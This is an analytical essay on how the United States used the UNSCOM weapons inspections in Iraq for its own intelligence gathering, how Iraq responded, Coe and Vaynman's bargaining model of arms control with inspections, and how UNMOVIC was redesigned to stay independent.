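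Butler, Ekéus and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, all denied knowing of such an operation. Their denials are consistent with the Post's report, which said the operation was hidden from UNSCOM. Butler told Frontline that he could not rule out that others had been "piggy-backing" on the inspections, and that if they had, it was wrong.

Ritter's interview with Frontline offers some support. Ritter said that he came across activity in Iraq, while Ekéus was still chairman, that looked like intelligence collection for the United States, and that he did not think Ekéus had approved it. He took his concerns to Duelfer. By Ritter's account, Duelfer replied that he could not talk about it and advised Ritter to stop digging, or he would have a problem with the FBI. Ritter then gave Duelfer a page-and-a-half memorandum and let the matter drop. He said he did not tell Ekéus because he was an American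 "above all else", and conceded that this might have been cowardly.

By Ritter's account, UNSCOM's deputy chairman discouraged an inspector from investigating possible spying at UNSCOM's premises. But Ritter is the only source for this conversation. He refused to confirm that the suspicious activity involved antennas, and said he could have been completely wrong. His earlier statements do not strengthen his account either. He had insisted to Vest and Madsen that no American spies could have worked under UNSCOM cover in Baghdad without his knowledge, but veteran intelligence officers told the same reporters that he probably would not have known.

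| | Portable scanners, 1996–97 | Automated monitors, from March 1998 | Antennas in the camera system, from 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it? | Ekéus | The United States, which says UNSCOM asked for the equipment; Butler denies handing over control | US intelligence, according to the Post |
| Who held the raw data? | UNSCOM's inspectors, then decoders in Britain, Israel and the United States | The NSA | US intelligence |
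| Who decided what UNSCOM received? | The decoding countries; Israel returned full transcripts | The NSA | UNSCOM received nothing |
| Did it serve UNSCOM's mandate? | Yes, though it also picked up presidential security | In part | No |
| How good is the evidence? | US officials and Ekéus confirmed it | US officials confirmed it; they and Ritter dispute the motive | Unnamed officials and documents; Washington did not confirm it |

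### What Washington admitted, and how

The Post had known much of the story since the autumn of 1998, but held back details of sources and methods after American officials said publishing them would damage national security. On 6 January 1999 the Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to penetrate Saddam Hussein's security services. Some of their information came from people around Annan, who the reports said had convincing evidence.

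In one of the first official answers, State Department spokesman James Rubin said that, as far as he knew, Americans had never worked with UNSCOM staff to gather intelligence in order to weaken Saddam Hussein's government. As Lippman and Goshko pointed out, this did not rule out an operation that aimed to find weapons but also produced material that Washington used for other ends. Butler made a broader denial, saying that UNSCOM had "never conducted spying for anybody". Annan's spokesman said that the Secretary-General had no evidence that UNSCOM had assisted American intelligence. But the spokesman also said that Annan did not oversee UNSCOM's operations and knew little about its daily work, so Annan's lack of evidence is little indication of whether UNSCOM had helped.

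American officials changed their position within a day or so. On 7 January the New York Times reported on its front page that, according to officials, American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. Solomon's *War and forgetfulness a bloody media game* quotes the story. By the next morning officials had confirmed to the Post that the United States had intercepted the radio traffic, shared part of it with Butler and Duelfer, and kept the rest. Until then they had denied using any intelligence connected with UNSCOM for American purposes. Most of them still spoke anonymously, but the admission carries weight because it contradicted their earlier denials. They made it to rebut the more serious charge that the inspections had been a front for overthrowing Saddam Hussein.

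The people who leaked the story had motives too. Rubin blamed officials on the 38th floor of the UN building, where Annan had his office, and several sources told Lippman and Goshko that Annan's team wanted to get rid of Butler. That may explain the timing and tone of the leaks, but the U.S. government soon confirmed the central facts.

### Ritter as a witness

Ritter resigned in August 1998, months before the newspapers published any of this. He accused the United States of undermining UNSCOM by cutting off its intelligence, and of blocking inspections that might lead to a confrontation with Iraq. American officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter. Butler told Frontline that he had refused some of Ritter's proposed inspections himself, because they would not have worked or would have harmed UNSCOM politically.

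Ritter is a strong witness on the first operation because he proposed it and helped to run it, and other people confirm the main points. He is less reliable on what happened after March 1998. He told Lynch that by the time he resigned, the Americans had not given UNSCOM any briefings on the new intercepts. But Washington had restricted the material to Butler and Duelfer, so Ritter could have seen nothing while they were receiving transcripts. He had also lost an operation he had built, and he disliked the people who took it over.

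Ritter's most dramatic allegation concerns June 1996, when the CIA was backing a coup by officers of the Special Republican Guard. An UNSCOM team was then in Iraq demanding to inspect the Guard's sites, and according to Ritter nine of its members came from the CIA's covert action branch. He told Frontline that Ekéus knew such people worked on the teams and valued their skill at operating in hostile territory. An Iraqi official told Ritter that the inspectors were being used to support the coup. Ritter rejected this at the time but later thought the Iraqis might have known something he did not. He admits he has no direct evidence. The timing is suspicious, but UNSCOM had its own reasons to inspect those sites, given what Hussein Kamel had said about the guards.

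Butler believed Ritter had given four or five contradictory explanations of what went wrong. He also disputed a key episode in Ritter's book, in which Butler meets Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, in Bahrain and then cancels an inspection. Butler said the meeting never took place.

### The December 1998 air strikes

On 16 December 1998 the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, four days of air strikes on Iraq. The official aim was to weaken Iraq's weapons programmes and its ability to threaten its neighbours, but the target list suggests a further aim. William Arkin, an independent defence analyst, published a breakdown of the list in the Washington Post a month later, in *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (1999). Of 100 targets, 35 belonged to Iraq's air defences and only 13 to its chemical, biological or missile programmes. Another 49 were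 part of the regime itself, including palaces, secret police offices and the barracks of particular guard battalions. A fifth of all the targets were connected with protecting Saddam Hussein, whereas American aircraft had hit only two such sites in the 1991 war.

Did UNSCOM's work help to choose these targets? There are two versions of the claim, and the evidence for them differs.

Arkin writes that the folders UNSCOM had compiled on particular buildings, in order to inspect them, became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used. His account is fairly strong because he had the target list and had communicated with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning, although he does not name them or reproduce a folder. It could also be true without any secret eavesdropping. An inspector's plan for entering a headquarters has to show where the building is and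 what happens inside, and the American government had several legitimate ways to get such information, including its own U-2 photographs.

The other version concerns the radio intercepts. In April 1999, Seymour Hersh wrote in the New Yorker, in a passage that Hamre quotes, that the American technicians concentrated on Saddam Hussein once they controlled the system. He reported that they found a pattern in Saddam's visits to his mistresses at two houses, and that cruise missiles destroyed both houses in December 1998. If Hersh is right, the United States used a weapons inspection to try to kill a head of state. But the passage names no source, and nobody in the American government has confirmed it.

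Officials conceded much less, telling Time that the devices had recorded information that could help to track Saddam Hussein's guards and supply details about possible bombing targets, but that it "helped us only moderately". Others told Lippman and Gellman that the material Washington kept had been of little value in its campaign against the Iraqi government. These officials wanted to play down the affair, so their low estimates are weak evidence, but they did not deny that the intercepts could be useful to a bomber crew. Leavy denied that the administration had used any intelligence gathered in support of UNSCOM to pursue regime change. His denial does not fully settle whether the intelligence was used in the air strikes, because Washington did not describe them as an attempt to change the regime.

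Lynch thought it unclear whether the planners had used the intercepts, but he noted that the bombs hit several organisations that the inspectors had been studying. They also hit the home of Abid Hamid Mahmoud, who ran both the concealment effort and Saddam Hussein's personal security. Ritter alleged that the Americans bombed sites he had identified as an inspector. Butler told Frontline that he strongly doubted it, because the Pentagon had a vast range of information and would not rely on one source for targeting. But even if the planners checked a target against several sources, they may have first learned of it from UNSCOM. To settle the matter, someone would have to trace a target back through the American planning files to the photograph, inspection report or intercept that first identified it.

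## What the spying cost, and a model of why

Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM on 5 August 1998, five months before newspapers reported the eavesdropping. After the United States and Britain threatened to attack, Iraq promised on 14 November to resume cooperation, then broke that promise. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before the Desert Fox air strikes, and UNSCOM never returned. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) gives these dates in its chapter on Iraq, *Sanctions with Inspectors*.

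The search for banned weapons stopped for almost four years. UNSCOM had run "the most intrusive disarmament regime in history", but by September 1999 MERIP's *Clipped Wings, Sharp Claws* (1999) was describing it as dead. Britain and the Netherlands proposed a successor, and the United States softened the text to meet French and Russian objections, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. Resolution 1284 created the new body and offered to suspend sanctions after 120 days of good Iraqi cooperation. France, Russia and China, three of the Security Council's five permanent members, still abstained.

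Washington had shut the same three countries out of the intercepted material, but the split began before the spying. By 1994 France and Russia wanted to relax sanctions gradually to reward partial compliance, while the United States and Britain insisted on complete disarmament first. The CIA later judged that international support for sanctions and inspections was dwindling by the summer of 1995, and UNSCOM's scanners did not reach Iraq until 1996. The disclosures of 1999 probably made it harder for anyone to argue for UNSCOM's return.

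The newspaper reports also came too late to explain Iraq's own decision not to cooperate, but Iraq had other grounds for suspicion. It was tapping the inspectors' telephones and faxes, and knew by early 1998 at the latest that UNSCOM was working with Israel. How much did this knowledge contribute to its refusal to cooperate?

### Why Iraq obstructed the inspectors

The simplest explanation is that Iraq had weapons to hide. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq*, written before the 2003 war, blames UNSCOM's failure on systematic Iraqi deception. According to the Washington Institute's *Uncovering Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction*, UNSCOM concluded that Saddam Hussein decided in 1991 to conceal his banned programmes and gave the job to four security services.

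For the early years this is largely right, although Iraq was mostly hiding past work. Just after the Gulf War, Saddam ordered work on uranium centrifuges to resume. Then, fearing another attack, he had his officials secretly destroy the weapons and declare only what the inspectors already knew about. At Rashdiya, where Iraq had developed the centrifuges, staff tore the laboratory down to its frame, removed the topsoil and built an exact replica with no detectable trace of enriched uranium. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Saddam also wanted to keep the ability to rebuild his weapons later. The eavesdropping had not yet begun, so it cannot explain this early concealment.

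Pauly uses what he calls the assurance dilemma to explain why a government would hide weapons it had already destroyed. A threat works only if the target believes that giving in will end the punishment, and Saddam doubted this from the start. In a recorded meeting in August 1991, he complained that he had given up everything and the Americans had offered nothing in return, "not even a piece of bread". His advisers feared that each new admission would anger Washington and embarrass the governments that defended Iraq at the UN.

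Events in 1995 bore them out. After Hussein Kamel defected, Iraq handed over a large store of documents. The CIA judged in 2004 that this had been a genuine attempt to come clean, but at the time foreign governments took the documents as proof that Iraq was an accomplished liar. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes the same trap, in which sanctions were unlikely to be lifted whether Iraq disclosed more or kept denying. She adds that Iraq's leaders also struggled to control their own officials. Pauly explains that some of those officials were afraid to disclose things even when they had permission, in case Saddam was angry.

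The political scientist Gregory Koblentz offers a different explanation for the late 1990s. Working from tapes and documents that American forces captured in 2003, he argues that Iraq was by then protecting the people who kept Saddam alive. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build on his research and set out the main evidence:

- Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sensitive sites such as Saddam's palaces and the premises of the Special Security Organisation.
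- The same places caused the most trouble in negotiations over access.
- On the tapes, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Neither Koblentz nor Pauly found evidence that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons, a theory that became popular after the invasion.

The timing fits Koblentz's account. UNSCOM's investigation of the concealment soon led it to the Special Republican Guard, and the Washington Institute's *Dismantling Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* records standoffs at the Guard's sites in March and June 1996. Ekéus then agreed with Tariq Aziz that UNSCOM could enter every site but would respect Iraq's "legitimate" security concerns. The Heritage Foundation thought renegotiated access rules of this kind watered down the inspections. If Koblentz is right, this agreement responded to a real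 fear, though Iraq kept obstructing the inspectors.

Pauly accepts that fear for the regime mattered, but finds it a strong explanation mainly after 1998, because until then Saddam's circle was still discussing how to get sanctions lifted. A week before the final break, Saddam complained to his colleagues that Iraq had met 95 percent of the demands and might spend another ten years on the rest. "We have nothing; not even one screw," he said. His complaint was about sanctions, and Pauly quotes nothing about spies from that meeting.

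Pauly's account of why Iraq saw no benefit in admitting inspectors fits with Koblentz's account of why it saw danger in doing so, despite their different emphases. Saddam told his advisers more than once that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. If sanctions were going to stay either way, Iraq gained nothing by admitting inspectors, and any danger they posed was a reason to keep them out.

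The spying therefore probably contributed to UNSCOM's collapse, but the collapse may have happened without it. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq gave up its weapons. After that, Iraq might have thrown out even honest inspectors. Honest inspectors would also have had to question Saddam's guards and search his palaces, because the evidence pointed to them. The eavesdropping made matters worse because it gave Iraq a sound reason to refuse to cooperate, while outsiders took the refusal as a sign of guilt.

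### When rivals can agree without inspections

Coe and Vaynman turn this problem into a general theory of why two rivals seldom agree not to arm, even though arming is expensive and both should gain from such a deal. They argue that the real obstacle is that inspections would show each side more than whether the other is cheating. The usual explanation is fear of cheating, but they reply that a state can prove it is not cheating by letting the other side inspect.

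The model has two states, A and B. B could build new weapons, and A wants to prevent it. In Iraq's case, A is the United States and B is Iraq. In each period, A either takes a costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions, support for a coup or an arms build-up of its own, or offers B a share of whatever is in dispute. If B accepts, it then decides whether to invest in weapons. Under an arms control deal, B promises not to invest and A makes more generous offers in return. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends.

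Suppose first that B admits no inspectors, so A has only its own spies and satellites. A deal is then possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The symbols mean the following:

- δ (delta) is the weight that both states put on the next period compared with the present one. It lies between 0 and 1.
- λ (lambda) is the chance that one period of investment produces the weapons.
- k is what that investment costs B.
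- τ (tau) is the chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus, or what the two states together gain from the deal compared with what they would get if it collapsed.
- W is what B can expect from a conflict, counting all future periods, once it has the new weapons.
- V is what B can expect if A catches it and the deal collapses.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. With probability λ, the investment works and B moves from V to W. That gain arrives one period later, so it is multiplied by δ. B loses k whether or not the investment works.

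The left-hand side is what B stands to lose by cheating. A discovers the cheating if the investment succeeds, since B will then reveal its new weapons to bargain with them, or if the investment fails and A notices the attempt. The probability of discovery is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ). A can take away at most S, the whole surplus, because A would be better off with no deal than giving B a larger reward.

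As an invented example, let δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.05, S = 0.6 and W − V = 2, and suppose A detects one failed attempt in five, so τ = 0.2.

- Left: 0.9 × [0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8] × 0.6 = 0.19
- Right: −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.31

B has more to gain than to lose, so no deal holds. For B's gain and loss to balance, τ must rise to about 0.47, meaning A must catch nearly half of all failed attempts. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

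The condition is easier to meet for weapons that take longer to build. If λ falls to 0.1 with everything else unchanged, the left side is 0.15 and the right side is 0.13, so the deal holds even though A still detects only one failed attempt in five. A battleship, which takes years to build in an open dockyard, is easier to limit than a weapon that a few people can assemble quickly in a shed.

### How inspections can wreck the deal they are meant to save

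If A's own intelligence is too weak, B can admit inspectors, which raises τ. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections reveal only whether B is arming, some deal is always possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Detection does not have to be perfect. A deal is possible because, with good enough inspections, A would learn about cheating at once and could respond as fast as it could without a deal. Neither state is militarily worse off for having tried, and both save the cost of an arms race.

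Real inspectors also pick up collateral information, which can make an attack or a coup more likely to succeed. A may then prefer attacking to keeping the deal. Call X what A can expect from a conflict that it starts while B is open to inspection. A deal with inspections must meet the transparency requirement and also a second condition:

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right-hand side is everything the two states have to share. The disputed issues are worth 1 in each period, which adds up to 10 over all future periods when δ is 0.9. The left-hand side adds up what each state could get by openly breaking the deal. A would attack while it can still see inside B, and B would expel the inspectors and then arm. The 1 at the front is the present period, which the two have already divided. If the left-hand side is larger, no division can satisfy both states. Coe and Vaynman call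 this inequality the security requirement.

The invented numbers illustrate how little spying the deal may be able to survive. The deal saves the two states 0.6. B needs about 0.34 of that to prefer keeping the inspectors to expelling them and arming, which leaves about 0.26 for A. Suppose inspections raise τ to 0.6. If what the inspectors see makes attacking worth 0.2 more to A than a collapsed deal without inspections, the 0.26 is enough to satisfy A and the agreement survives. (The transparency requirement also rises, to about 0.55 if B loses what A gains, but 0.6 still meets it.) If it makes attacking worth 0.4 more, the agreement fails, even though A would catch most cheating.

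B can foresee this and refuses to let the inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman's online appendix adds a point that applies directly to Iraq. When there is no deal, A already knows that B will arm, so B gains nothing by concealing it. B still keeps inspectors out, but only because they would make B easier to attack. A state's refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence that it is hiding something forbidden.

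How much an inspection reveals depends partly on what else is at the site. Inspectors enforce a ban on producing nuclear material by visiting a few large plants. Enforcing a ban on turning that material into bombs might require them to search many military bases, because the work is small-scale, quick and easy to pass off as ordinary explosives testing. Those searches would expose far more of a country's defences.

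In principle, a neutral inspection body could solve this problem. It could enter any building, tell A only whether B was complying, and keep the rest to itself, so X would stay low however much the inspectors saw. But B must believe that A has not penetrated the body, and Coe and Vaynman cite UNSCOM as a case where the United States reportedly had. On this reading, the main harm of the eavesdropping was that UNSCOM lost its value as a buffer, because once Iraq thought that the United States could see whatever the inspectors saw, admitting them was little different from admitting the United States.

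### Iraq as a test case

Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq fits every part of the theory. Iraq was strongly tempted to cheat, since it had already made chemical and biological weapons, had come close to making a nuclear one, and still had the scientists to start again. American intelligence was poor at detecting such work from outside. It had missed much of the nuclear programme before 1991 and most of the biological programme afterwards. In 1997, 1999 and 2002, American agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They based this almost entirely on presumption, reasoning that Iraq was so good at hiding things that a lack of evidence meant little.

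Only intrusive inspections could have settled the question, and Saddam had most reason to fear those. The United States was covertly helping his opponents try to overthrow him. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had to see them, but he also lived in them. Coe and Vaynman add that the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. That claim is as unproved as Ritter's similar allegation, but the theory requires only that Saddam believed it.

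A few American intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq might be protecting its leader, but senior officials mistook each refusal for a sign of hidden weapons.

The paper also claims that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections, which would have reassured the United States and prevented the 2003 war. This is the weakest part of its case. Its evidence that inspections could have satisfied Washington is the Iraq Survey Group, which established that the weapons were gone. But the Survey Group worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen, and no ruler would have agreed to inspections on those terms.

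It is also doubtful that proof of disarmament would have prevented the invasion. Pauly cites reports that President Bush told a group of senators in March 2002 that he was going to remove Saddam. Iraq readmitted inspectors that November, and the United States invaded anyway. Stieb's *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides scholars of the war into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration mainly feared Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists, and the other that it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second school is right, even perfect inspections would have removed only the public reason for the war.

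### Battleships and missiles

The theory fits two other periods better. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could count battleships, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Checking limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections, because a country could call up civilians and switch its airliner factories to making bombers. The British Admiralty objected that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to protect it from Germany.

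During the Cold War, satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union count missiles in fixed silos without visiting each other, which made the first agreements on strategic arms possible. Medium-range missiles on mobile launchers were harder to find. In the early 1980s American negotiators proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms at their own secret sites. The two countries' 1987 treaty had narrower inspection rules. At one Soviet factory, for example, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

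The missile case is particularly good evidence because agreement followed a change in the method of inspection, while the weapons stayed much the same. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases were therefore important, but three hand-picked cases cannot show how often the trade-off prevents a deal.

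### What the model leaves out

Some of the model's simplifications probably matter little. Coe and Vaynman assume that inspections cost nothing to run, that A never accuses B falsely, and that B either arms or does not. They explain why relaxing these assumptions would not change the main result, although frequent false alarms would make deals harder to sustain.

A more serious assumption is that both states know everything except whether B is secretly investing, so A knows how dangerous inspections are to B. According to the paper itself, Washington did not know this about Iraq, and its ignorance was a large part of the tragedy. The model therefore explains Iraq's resistance to inspections better than Washington's misunderstanding of it.

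David Lake raised a related objection to an earlier model by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, on which Coe and Vaynman build. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, Lake credits such theories with drawing attention to the problems of trust and information that lead to war. But in a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva, he argues that uncertainty about Iraq's weapons cannot explain the invasion, because the Bush administration was certain about them, though wrong. Someone already convinced may treat an inspection that finds nothing as further proof that the other side hides things well.

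The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker. It leaves out the frightened officials whom Braut-Hegghammer describes, a US Congress that would have attacked any president who eased sanctions, and a Security Council whose members want different things.

Vaynman has since addressed some of these gaps in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), which counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states, and argues that doubt about a rival can help produce them. A state that is sure its enemy will cheat does not negotiate, but if a new leader or a domestic crisis makes it less sure, a deal with strict monitoring becomes worth the risk. In September 1987, three months before Reagan signed the missile treaty, his advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. This explanation and the one about the factory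 sensor could both be right, since political doubt could have made the two sides willing to try a deal and the sensor could have made it safe.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) asks which technologies make the trade-off worst. It compares 24 military technologies on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and on how widely armies and businesses use them. When the uses are hard to distinguish and the technology is widespread, as with drones and cyber weapons, inspectors have to look closely and would see much that is unrelated to the inspection. The paper calls this the "dead zone" and finds almost no agreements in it. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to distinguish, but the technology has few uses, so states have been able to accept close inspection. Iraq does not fit this pattern well, because it put its nuclear secrets in the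 care of Saddam's bodyguards, which made inspecting its nuclear programme as sensitive as inspecting his palace. The same two measures can be applied to the computing power used to train AI.

Better instruments will not necessarily help, because a small satellite or drone that improves monitoring may improve espionage just as much (Vaynman 2021, *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*). Vaynman argues that a new technology's effect on arms control depends partly on whether states can show each other that they control what information it collects. After March 1998, UNSCOM could not have shown Iraq that it had such control, because the recordings went straight to Fort Meade.

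## How UNMOVIC was redesigned, and the spying that came from outside

On 30 January 1999, three weeks after American officials admitted to the eavesdropping, the Security Council asked Brazil's ambassador to the UN, Celso Amorim, to lead a panel on getting inspectors back into Iraq. Amorim sent the Council the panel's report eight weeks later (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). The report does not mention the spying stories, but several of its recommendations seem to address them.

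The Council had asked for the panel to include expertise from UNSCOM, the IAEA and the UN Secretariat. The 20 members included Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's deputy chairman, whom Washington had let read its intercepts. Members like him knew what needed fixing, but their presence may also explain why the report blames nobody.

### What the panel recommended

The panel wanted fewer experts paid by governments, whom the UN calls "cost-free" personnel. It proposed that the UN employ more of the inspectors directly and bind every employee to an "enforceable Special Service Agreement".

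UNSCOM's inspectors had already pledged to report only to their chairman, so the new element was enforcement. The panel did not explain how enforcement would work. The UN can dismiss an employee who passes secrets to a government, but it has no criminal court of its own, and the government that received the secrets is unlikely to prosecute. The panel conceded that the system would need the full cooperation of member states.

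The panel also wanted the inspection body to set specifications for all monitoring equipment installed in Iraq, including the power units, and to buy new technology independently. The Washington Post had reported earlier that month that UNSCOM's camera system contained hidden antennas. A body that orders its own cameras and knows what should be inside them has a better chance of noticing an extra part. The panel gave no reason for the proposal, so it may only have been thinking about reliability. It also proposed independent funding, an in-house laboratory capability and the ability to interpret aerial photographs independently.

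The panel endorsed the one-way rule for intelligence, saying that the relationship with the governments that supply it "should be one-way only". It immediately qualified this by allowing "dialogue" with suppliers to clarify what they had sent. But an inspector's questions can also give suppliers information. For example, asking whether a tip refers to the building with the new roof tells the supplier that the building has a new roof.

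The panel expected governments to share more information with an inspection organisation they trusted to keep their secrets.

The United States welcomed the report and Iraq rejected it, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *UN Disarmament Panel Makes Recommendations on Iraq* (1999). Iraq complained in a 24-page memorandum that the new system used practically the same procedures "under a new label". But its main objection was to sanctions, and its UN ambassador said he saw no way out unless the Council lifted them. Better protection against spying would probably not have been enough to get inspectors back in. Hans Blix thought Iraq readmitted them in 2002 mainly because of the American military build-up.

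### Blix's organisational plan

Blix became UNMOVIC's chairman in March 2000. He later told the Iraq Inquiry (2010), Britain's official investigation of the war, that the intelligence scandal had discredited all of UNSCOM, and that he was determined to have inspectors who answered only to the UN. His model was the international civil service that Eric Drummond, a British official, had built at the League of Nations after the First World War.

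Blix turned the panel's advice into rules in an organisational plan, which the United Nations (2000) published on 6 April. The main ones were these:

- The UN would pay the staff and employ them under its own contracts. UNMOVIC could use experts paid by governments only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval.
- Most staff would come under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN employees to seek or receive instructions from any government, and forbids governments to try to influence them.
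- UNMOVIC would keep rosters of outside specialists for inspections that needed extra skills. They had to complete its training before joining a roster, and would receive a UN contract whenever it called them up.
- Staff would share details such as the sites and timing of inspections on a need-to-know basis, meaning that each person would see only what their own task required. The same applied to the central database.
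- Governments could deliver intelligence only to the chairman or to a new Office for Outside Information. The official in charge would assess it and show sensitive material only to the chairman and people the chairman named.

The last rule gave governments a single entry point for passing information to UNMOVIC, so the chairman could at least know which governments were talking to it and about what. At UNSCOM, a government could pass a tip to a compatriot on the inspection team and hear back from the same person, a weakness that contracts could not address. The plan kept the panel's exception for dialogue and widened it slightly, so that UNMOVIC could also tell suppliers what kind of information it wanted.

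After a week, the Security Council approved the plan in the United Nations' *Letter dated 13 April 2000 from the President of the Security Council* (2000).

Some useful changes had little to do with contracts. UNSCOM's teams had travelled through Gateway, a facility on an American base in Bahrain, where they were briefed on the way in and debriefed on the way out. An inspector on a UN contract could reveal as much to American officers there as one on an army salary. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that he did not think debriefing inspectors there was a very good idea. His plan still included a field office in Bahrain, in a purpose-built building, but UNMOVIC ended up using Cyprus as its transit point.

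### The one-way rule in practice

Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that he and Mohamed ElBaradei, his successor at the IAEA, were glad to receive tips from intelligence agencies for their inspections in 2002 and 2003, on the understanding that "the traffic is one way". But he added that UNMOVIC had probably told the agencies whether their tips had led to anything. He said a rigid chairman would have made them wait for his report to the Security Council, but he thought it reasonable to be a little more flexible.

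He had sounded stricter at a public event in March 2004, where he said that the agencies understood there was "no quid pro quo" (Bonnie Azab Powell, *Seeking the Truth*, 2004). The two statements are compatible if he meant that nobody could get access in exchange for a tip. Either way, those who supplied tips learned something in return.

The intelligence agencies suggested about 100 sites, and UNMOVIC had time to visit about 30. None contained a weapon of mass destruction. The inspectors did find illegally imported missile engines, and a British tip led them to a store of nuclear documents. Without the agencies' help, they also found some empty munitions designed for chemical weapons at a site that Iraq had declared.

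Blix thought these results should have alarmed London and Washington, because they showed how poor the agencies' sources were. British witnesses had told the Iraq Inquiry with some pride that four tips in ten were hits. Blix replied that a hit should have meant a weapon of mass destruction. This evidence about the quality of the intelligence may have been the most valuable information the inspectors produced, and governments did not need a private channel to receive it. The inquiry's report recounts that Blix told the Security Council on 14 February 2003 that some tips had led to sites with nothing banned in them.

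In the same briefing he mentioned that inspectors had found conventional munitions at some of these sites, which showed that Iraq was moving ordinary weapons around the country. This was collateral information. According to Powell, Blix accepted that Saddam Hussein had a valid fear that inspectors would tell foreign intelligence agencies about such weapons and so give them easy targets. The passage that the inquiry quotes names no locations, but a government that had supplied a tip already knew the location, so learning what the inspectors had found there would tell it where the weapons were. The one-way rule cannot prevent this unless the inspectors also refuse to reveal whether a tip was right.

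UNMOVIC relied less than UNSCOM on any one supplier of images. It could buy satellite images commercially, which UNSCOM could not do in the 1990s, although it still received images from the United States and France. Iraq resisted flights by the American U-2 until about February 2003. Blix then proposed adding French Mirages, Russian aircraft and German drones, and Iraq's objections softened. He thought Iraq found an international operation less humiliating.

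The clearest case of unequal access came through UNMOVIC's college of commissioners rather than its inspectors. Early in March 2003, UNMOVIC's staff were completing the "cluster document", a long paper on unresolved questions about Iraq's weapons. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, read it on his flight to a Security Council meeting. He had obtained it through the British commissioner, and Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, had obtained it through the American one. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that other Council members did not have the same access, and that he did not know whether Straw should have had the paper. Straw treated it as a revelation about Iraqi obstruction, although most of it concerned the 1990s.

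UNMOVIC's rules for employees could not have closed this route, because it ran through the advisers who reviewed the inspectors' work. Blix also suspected a leak lower in the organization. Near the end of the inspections, an American assistant secretary of state complained to him that UNMOVIC had not reported a drone and another device. The official put photographs on Blix's desk and refused to say where they came from. Blix assumed that the Americans had a mole in Iraq, but he offered no other evidence.

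### Whether independence cost too much

In October 2002, a month before the inspectors returned, the Heritage Foundation predicted that UNMOVIC would be even less effective than UNSCOM. It argued that choosing staff from a wide range of countries would sacrifice expertise, and that career UN officials would have an interest in declaring their own inspections a success. It quoted former UNSCOM inspectors who warned that UNMOVIC would be "a team of rookies" facing an experienced intelligence service. It recommended going back to borrowing staff from governments.

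UNMOVIC lost much of UNSCOM's experience. By April 2000 about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and the rest had to compete for the new UN jobs. But inspections had stopped more than a year earlier, so many might have left even without the redesign. UNMOVIC tried to make up for the lost experience through training. By late January 2003 it had 100 inspectors among its 260 staff, and a course in Vienna was meant to produce a pool of 350 qualified experts, according to the Iraq Inquiry.

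UN contracts did not exclude people from the countries with the most expertise. The Institute for Public Accuracy, an American group that supplies journalists with expert comment, cited Blix as saying that UNMOVIC had 30 inspectors from the United States, more than from any other country. This helps to answer the complaint about lost expertise, but it weakens the case that the contracts made UNMOVIC independent, because inspectors paid by the UN can still have the ties to their old agencies that Hatt described.

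Heritage also complained that UNMOVIC's inspectors would have no direct access to intelligence. This was true for most of them, since the chairman decided who saw it. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that studies nuclear weapons programmes, objected to a complete ban on telling governments what inspectors had found. It argued that governments would stop sending good tips under such a ban. A government that learns one of its sources is repeatedly wrong can stop relying on that source, and one that sees inspectors using its information well is more likely to send more. The institute wanted two-way sharing under a controlled procedure, limited to the inspectors' mandate, which is close to what Blix ended up doing.

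Governments gave UNMOVIC some intelligence and withheld some. Before inspections resumed, Blix said in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* that his contacts with intelligence agencies had produced nothing significant. He received the 100 or so tips after the inspectors entered Iraq. Britain offered intelligence support, and the Iraq Inquiry records that the Foreign Office did not want to damage UNMOVIC's credibility as an independent body. But UNMOVIC suspected that Iraq still had anthrax partly because of a CIA document that the Americans would not show Blix. It is hard to blame the new contracts for this selective sharing, because Ekéus had complained of it too, when governments paid most of his experts.

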